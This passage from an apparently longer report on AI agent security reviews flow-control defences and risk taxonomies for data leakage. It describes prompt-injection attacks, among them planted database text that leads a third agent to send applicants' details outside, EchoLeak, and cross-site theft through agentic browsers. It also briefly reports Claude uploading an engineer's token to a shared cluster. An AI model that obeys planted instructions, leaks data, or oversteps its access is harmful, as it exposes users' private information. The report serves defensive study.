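Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way for planted text to get past CaMeL when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants and passed a summary to a third agent to send to a colleague. The database contained planted instructions, which the first two agents treated as data. But the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions from the coordinator, and it sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

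The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped every attack in their tests but lowered the task completion rate on the equipment benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. It can lose track of a secret when a program's decisions depend on that secret, and its retries after a refusal can leak information a little at a time. FIDES has a related gap by design. It tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues judged that closing this gap would mean forbidding almost any call that affects a less trusted place once the agent has read a secret.

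Garby and colleagues built their own system, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. This is some evidence that a sound guarantee need not halve an agent's usefulness, although there are only 16 banking tasks.

### How far labels spread

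Hiding data and dividing work among agents both slow label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how much the division of work can achieve. They simulated teams of agents on more than 9,000 random tasks, each with between 4 and 20 tool calls, and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the strict label for the rest of the task. The researchers then measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one:

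$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{sensitive tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

In the simulation, larger teams had lower losses because each agent's separate context acts as a barrier. Letting agents pass data directly to whoever needed it, instead of through a coordinator, also reduced losses. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents always helped, so a company might have one agent handle banking and keep that agent away from everything else. But more connections between agents mean more to monitor, and even the best arrangement left some loss. The figures do not predict how many tasks would fail, because the simulation used no language models and a call under a strict label may still be permitted.

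Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification, a controlled way of lowering a label. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep may make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for declassification. It adds that existing methods slow agents down substantially.

Another approach is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, this removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of runs. In the office example, such a miss could leak the purchase price. The method gives up some of the certainty that makes flow control attractive.

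### Who supplies the labels

Someone also has to label what is secret. An email lists its sender and recipients, but a file in a shared folder may show only who can open it. Costa and colleagues concede that even an email may have been shared more widely than its addresses suggest. FIDES treats the user's request as public by default. If the office worker mentions the purchase in her request, the agent could include it in a web search without breaking a rule, unless she or the software had given the request a stricter label.

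The labels also have to distinguish between parts of a model's context, which mixes text from many sources. A single label for the whole context makes everything in it as secret as its most secret sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists finer labeling as an open challenge and suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from.

*APPA* (2026) is a design for agents that use unlabelled tools, which include most MCP tools today. A company can add labels gradually, so it needs less work before it can start. A separate step labels the unlabelled data within limits set in advance. The safety argument assumes that this step never chooses a less restrictive label than full labelling would have given, so the step still has to recognise secrets correctly.

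### Who approves the exceptions

When a rule blocks a legitimate call, the software can ask the user to allow it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this improves on current practice, because agents such as Codex and Copilot already ask before many actions, whereas an agent with flow control needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, a basic version of such an agent reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when it plans.

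Prudentia needs fewer approvals than FIDES partly because it can ask the user whether to trust a source, instead of asking about each action. Suppose a colleague emails the user a list of ten jobs for the agent. FIDES would treat the email as untrusted, so each job might need approval. Prudentia can ask once whether the user trusts the email, and then do all ten. The user has fewer prompts to ignore, but wrongly trusting an email with planted instructions would remove the protection from everything the agent does next.

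Prudentia requires the user to approve each call that would release private information, because the researchers decided that whether to release it depends too much on the situation for blanket permission. Their counts assume that a person would approve every exception in a successful task. They don't measure whether people would notice a bad exception, which most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do.

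### Meta's Rule of Two

Rules that need fewer labels are easier to put into a product. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a limit on each session. Unless a person supervises it, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

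Meta applies this to an email assistant, which would ordinarily have all three:

| Property the assistant gives up | How the developer removes it |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it |
| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

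An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, the agent could research something on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is a crude form of flow control because it applies one label to the whole session.

The rule needs no list of readers, but it can't distinguish a canteen menu from a customer database if both count as private. It defends against planted instructions, and Meta says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, Meta would permit an internal coding agent that can access and change live systems but sees no untrusted text. The rule would not have prevented Claude from uploading an engineer's GitHub token to a shared cluster, because Claude wasn't following an attacker's instructions.

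### Sites an agent may read and sites it may act on

An agent in a browser can carry data between sites that the browser normally keeps apart. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits this. For each task, a component that receives no web content selects the relevant sites and sorts them into two groups. The agent may read sites in both groups, but it may click and type only on sites in the second. Data it has read may also go only to sites in the second group. If the agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a grocer's, the recipe site belongs in the first group and the grocer's in the second.

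Chrome, much like OpenAI, allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. It also asks the user before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites. This is one of the few prompts that appear before the agent reads something, and it is practical because Chrome asks only about sites on a list of sensitive ones, not about every page.

Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the second group. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests of several agentic browsers in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading a user's data on another. The researchers stole data across sites through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. They found that the same theft would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet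 if a planted instruction succeeded. In those products, a barrier that browsers used to enforce now depended on how well a model resisted manipulation.

### Checks on links

OpenAI checks whether a link's exact address was already public, so it doesn't need to label the user's data. It applies this check to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas and to Deep Research. If the check fails, the software either blocks the request or shows the user the information that would be sent and requests confirmation. The user can make a better decision from seeing that information than from seeing a file name.

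Useful links can fail the check too. A link to a car search may contain the user's city because the search needs it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have opted out of being catalogued by the company. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings would teach people to click through them, which is one reason it rejected a short list of trusted sites.

OpenAI says that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. The check doesn't establish that the page's content is trustworthy or that browsing is safe in other respects. Stopping an agent from typing a secret into a form on a public page would require a different control.

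### Approved addresses

A network allowlist is a list of the internet addresses that a program may contact. It is the simplest flow rule because it doesn't depend on what the agent has read. If the attacker's server isn't on the list, the data can't go there directly, even if the attacker has completely deceived the model or, as in Anthropic's exercise with the login keys, the user.

After the leak from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own address, the company stopped treating its list as a set of acceptable destinations and began treating each entry as permission to use every function reachable through that address. Allowing Cowork to contact Anthropic's servers had also allowed it to upload files to any customer's account there. In Denning's terms, the destination's label was too coarse, because one address covered both the user's account and the attacker's.

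Anthropic had to put the filter that now rejects other people's keys inside Cowork's virtual machine, because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. The filter also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which could have given data another way to leave. A company would need to review the functions of every service on its list in the same way, and a large provider's address may cover storage, forms and messaging.

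### Work that needs all three conditions

These controls are easiest to apply when an agent doesn't need all three of Willison's conditions. Much office work needs all of them. An assistant that answers a supplier's question about a delivery has to read the supplier's message, look in the company's files and send a reply. Meta's rule requires a person to supervise such an agent, but Meta concedes that supervision doesn't suit background processes where approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

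Willison thinks that designs like CaMeL can help developers who control the whole application, but not people who connect tools from different vendors themselves. He advises them to avoid the combination altogether, which is safe but rules out the assistant that answers suppliers.

Flow control can permit the reply if the delivery date is labeled as visible to the supplier and the rival's prices are not. The agent must also keep the two apart, since a reply based on both would get the stricter label. The software can enforce these labels, but someone at the company still has to decide what each supplier may know.

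## Whether risk taxonomies underrate reading

A company can't put flow controls around every agent, so it must decide which are dangerous enough to need them. Many start from a risk taxonomy, a published scheme that sorts threats into kinds or systems into levels. If the common taxonomies treat reading as harmless, premise 4 applies well beyond oversight based on reversibility.

Taxonomies are hard to compare because some rate harms or attacks, while others rate single tools or whole systems. They are easier to compare on a test case, such as a tool that lets an agent search a company's salary records but not change them. Where a taxonomy places this tool depends mostly on what it rates and on whether it counts loss of secrecy separately from other kinds of damage.

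### Secrecy in general computer security

Security specialists usually divide damage into three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means someone has learned what they shouldn't, a loss of integrity means someone has wrongly changed or destroyed data, and a loss of availability means people can't use a system when they need it. FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires federal agencies to rate their information as low, moderate or high on each, according to how much harm a loss would do.

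In one of the standard's examples, a law enforcement agency rates its most sensitive investigative records high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, a system takes the highest of its ratings, so a high confidentiality rating alone can put it in the top level. Agencies rate the information rather than the tool that opens it, so making the salary search read-only would not change the confidentiality rating.

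### Two scores for EchoLeak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage follows. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an unopened email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two scores. The record in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, shows where Microsoft and NIST differed:

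| Rating | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Microsoft and NIST both gave the attack the highest possible rating for ease. The "Scope" rating covers whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something outside that component's control. The record includes no reasons for their Scope ratings, but Microsoft may have treated the mailboxes and files that Copilot searched as separate systems, and NIST may have treated them as part of Copilot.

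Both scorers used CVSS version 3.1, which turns each kind of damage into a number (0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none) and combines the three:

$$\text{damage} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

NIST's ratings give a damage figure of 0.56. Multiplying that by 6.42 gives 3.6 points, and the ease of the attack adds 3.9, for a score of 7.5. Microsoft rated the damage to integrity as low rather than none, which raises the damage figure to 0.66. It also rated the scope as changed, which requires a formula that gives higher scores. The disagreement about scope affected the score more. NIST's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only its scope rating, and 8.2 if it had changed only its integrity rating.

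The CVSS formula gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight, but a flaw that only leaks data can't score above 7.5 unless the scope changes. An equally easy attack that destroyed the same data and stopped the service would score 9.1, because it would count under both integrity and availability. A good backup wouldn't lower that score, which doesn't account for how well the victim can recover. CVSS can therefore rank damage that the victim later repairs above a permanent leak. Version 4.0, from 2023, adds an optional rating for recovery, but it only covers getting a service running again and doesn't affect the score.

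The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) grades technical impact on a simpler two-level scale and gave EchoLeak the higher grade, "total". That grade covers complete disclosure of a system's information as well as complete control of its software.

Neither scale would apply to the salary search itself, because both rate flaws, and a tool that returns salaries to an agent with permission to see them is working correctly.

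### Lists of threats to language models and agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth in the 2023 edition to second in the 2025 edition, behind prompt injection.

OWASP's separate list for agents, dated 2026, has no entry named for disclosure. Most of its entries, such as agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, describe how an attack starts or spreads. If planted instructions made an agent send out the salary records, the theft would begin as goal hijack and continue as tool misuse. A manager who read only the ten titles might not realise that the list covers such thefts.

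MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides an attack into stages. Collection, in which the attacker gathers data, is a separate stage from exfiltration, in which the attacker sends it out, and ATLAS lists exfiltration through an agent's tools as one technique. An attacker who made an agent run the salary search would be collecting data, so under ATLAS a read can count as a hostile act before any data leaves. But ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques by severity.

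Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions as the two main risks for agents. Rogue actions are unintended actions, whether accidental or malicious. Google warns that agents greatly increase the risk of disclosure because they may have access to a user's email, files or entire computer.

The two risks overlap. Google classes an email to the wrong "Mike" as a rogue action, although the harm it describes is a leak of private data. Google recommends user approval as a control against both risks, but only for actions that "alter user data or act on the user's behalf". The salary search alters no user data, and whether it acts on the user's behalf depends on how broadly a developer reads that phrase, since almost everything an agent does is on somebody's behalf. Google's advice to give an agent only the permissions its task needs applies more clearly to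 the search.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, listed 38 threats to systems that use MCP. They kept a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. Three of the threats closely match problems that agents have with private data:

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| MCP-17 | An attacker chains harmless tools into a route for taking data out |
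| MCP-24 | The agent returns, logs or forwards sensitive data to an attacker |
| MCP-25 | The agent combines harmless facts, such as a name, a location and a schedule, into a sensitive one |

MCP-17 describes the danger in the office example, where neither reading mail nor fetching a page seemed risky alone. But the researchers also label each threat with categories from STRIDE, an older security scheme, and they list MCP-17 under tampering and denial of service, not information disclosure, so anyone who searched the list for disclosure would miss it. They also group MCP-17 with threats that require keeping outside text separate from instructions, and the other two with threats that require monitoring data flows. A company that monitored data flows might catch all three.

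MCP-38 doesn't treat reading private data as a threat in itself, but it does include tools with more access than they need, such as a sales tool that can retrieve any Salesforce record when it needs only one type. The salary search would count as this threat if the agent had no use for salaries.

### Singapore's framework

Governments and universities more often rate whole agents than single attacks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists factors that affect how much harm an agent could do. Three of them give different answers about the salary search:

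| Factor | IMDA's contrast | Effect on the salary search |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | Personal customer data or public information | Raises the risk |
| Scope of actions | Writing to a database or only reading it | Lowers the risk |
| Reversibility | Emailing outsiders or scheduling meetings | None, since the tool modifies nothing |

IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, so a company has to decide how to weigh them. On scope, IMDA notes that an agent with read-only access "cannot impact the database". That is true, but the agent could still harm employees by disclosing the salaries stored there.

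IMDA considers reversibility only for agents that can modify data or systems. Yet its example of a hard-to-reverse action is an email to an outside party, which needn't modify any of the sender's records. In the current edition, IMDA also warns that sensitive data poses a greater risk if the agent can store it between sessions. One sample agent in that edition can list the files in a folder but needs approval to open any of them, a rare example of requiring approval before an agent reads data.

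The first edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, also suggested where to require human approval. It counted sending communications as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data and making payments. It also suggested requiring approval when an agent opens a system or database outside the scope of its work. That rule could stop the salary search if the agent's job were to book meeting rooms, but not if it worked in payroll.

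For more detailed analysis, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through an agent's tools. It refers companies to the addendum introduced in *Securing Agentic AI* by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which also recommends mapping an agent's workflows to find where an attacker could get in. Taint tracing doesn't track secrets leaving the agent. It would show that a stranger's email can reach an agent with access to salaries, but someone would still have to mark the salaries as secret.

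A case study in the framework shows how rating an action as reversible can obscure the risk of a leak. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. It put access requests in its lowest tier, alongside password resets and status enquiries, and classed them all as "fully reversible". Its agent handles these requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos reasons that errors in this tier cause no lasting damage.

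If the agent wrongly gives someone access to the salary records, Dayos can withdraw the access, but that person will still know the salaries. *Can You Undo It?* puts changes to access rights two classes higher, in R3. Dayos does reserve "permission modifications" for humans, so the lowest tier may include only routine requests. The case study doesn't explain the difference.

### National agencies, a university and EU law

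On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It recommends human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as for "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress is traffic that leaves the organisation's network, so the agencies put sending data out in the same category as destroying it.

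The agencies don't include reading in that list. They deal with it earlier, when an organisation decides what an agent may access. They advise against ever giving an agent broad access to sensitive data, and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice wouldn't give the agent the salary search.

The agencies also recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS for identifying threats, but they warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models focus on the models and may not cover attacks unique to agents. They don't mention OWASP's newer list for agents in this warning, although they include it as further reading.

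Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts the university's AI systems into low, moderate and high risk by the data they handle, what they can do and how independently they work. The high level includes systems that handle health records and systems that can take irreversible actions. An agent that only searches patients' records would therefore seem to count as high risk.

But Stanford defines the low level as systems that meet "any" of several conditions, including being limited to read-only actions. Taken literally, the definitions rate the agent that searches patients' records as both low risk and high risk. Stanford calls data sensitivity "vital", so it presumably wants the stricter rating to apply, but a department in a hurry could use the read-only condition to justify the lower one.

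Stanford also names a primary risk for each kind of agent. For assistants that individuals use, such as Claude and ChatGPT, it is data exfiltration, which for Stanford includes people putting sensitive material into prompts and attachments. For agents that run a department's internal work, it is "privileged action at scale". A departmental agent may well have access to more private records than a personal assistant, so Stanford seems to base the primary risk more on what an agent can do than on what it can read.

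Stanford requires human approval for actions such as external communications, permission changes and deletions, but not for reading. It recommends limiting an agent's retrieval to specific folders, labels or individual records.

EU law doesn't use a read-only category. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Which rules apply depends on an agent's field, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk because of its effect on applicants, even though it could do both without changing a record. The secrecy of the CVs falls mainly under the GDPR. The researchers conclude that a provider's basic task is to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company would need much the same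 list to set up flow controls.

### The taxonomies compared

| Taxonomy | What it rates | Is secrecy a dimension of its own? | Where the salary search falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Information and systems | Yes, one of three | As high as the harm from a leak |
| CVSS | Software flaws | Yes, one of three | Not rated unless a flaw exposes the data |
| OWASP, language models | Risks to applications | Yes, second of ten | At risk of disclosure, but the tool has no rating |
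| OWASP, agents | Attacks and failures | No | Under tool misuse, if someone abuses it |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Yes, exfiltration is a stage | Under collection, if an attacker uses it |
| SAIF | Harms | Yes, one of two | At risk of disclosure, but approval may not apply |
| MCP-38 | Threats to MCP systems | Yes, as a STRIDE label | A possible link in a chain |
| Singapore's framework | Whole agents | Yes, one factor of several | High for data, low for scope |
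| Six agencies' guidance | Systems and actions | No, but it restricts sensitive data | An agent should not have it |
| University risk levels | Whole systems | Yes, by class of data | High, despite the read-only condition |

Only some of the threat lists in the table rank disclosure high. OWASP's list for language models does, and SAIF makes it one of two main risks. But MITRE ATLAS and MCP-38 don't rank their entries, and OWASP's list for agents doesn't name disclosure in any of its titles. The threat lists therefore only partly fit the contrast one might expect, in which they rank disclosure high and schemes that rate single tools rank reading low.

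MCP's read-only hint and class R0 in *Can You Undo It?* both treat a salary search as harmless, and OpenAI's manual would let a developer do the same. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, however, Claude rated medical lookups as riskier than changes to live websites. A scheme can therefore rate calls one at a time and still account for secrecy, if the rater considers what data each call returns.

The Singapore and Stanford schemes both rate whole systems. Each treats access to sensitive data as raising the risk and read-only access as lowering it, but neither explains how to weigh the two. A scheme designed to protect private information could therefore still underrate the risk of reading it.

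Some of the contrast also arises because OWASP ranks a complete event, in which private information reaches the wrong party, while a tool rating covers one step that may lead to such an event. Someone can consistently believe that the theft of salary records is a grave risk and that looking up a salary is usually safe.

### Rating the send instead of the read

Shavit's case for leaving local reads unchecked is also a defence of these taxonomies. A taxonomy doesn't have to rate reading as high-risk if it rates sending as high-risk, because the salary search does no harm until the salaries reach someone who isn't entitled to them.

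The defence depends on how broadly a taxonomy defines sending. In the office example, the agent disclosed the price of a planned purchase by requesting a web page whose address contained it. Stanford requires approval for "external communications" and Singapore's first edition for "sending communications", and most readers would take both phrases to mean emails and messages. Google's phrase about acting on the user's behalf may or may not include a page visit. The agencies' "network egress" clearly does, because every web request leaves the network, but an organisation that took the term literally would have to approve every page an agent opened.

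When several people share an agent, none of these phrases clearly covers its reply to one of them. A reply can reveal a colleague's salary without leaving the company's network, and few people would call it an external communication.

A rating for sending also can't show how much an agent could leak. Suppose two agents have the same email tool, but one can read only the canteen menu while the other can read every salary in the company. Their emails would get the same strict rating, although one mistake by the second agent could expose everyone's salary. Whoever decides whether to deploy an agent therefore has to consider what it can read, even if nobody needs to approve each read later.
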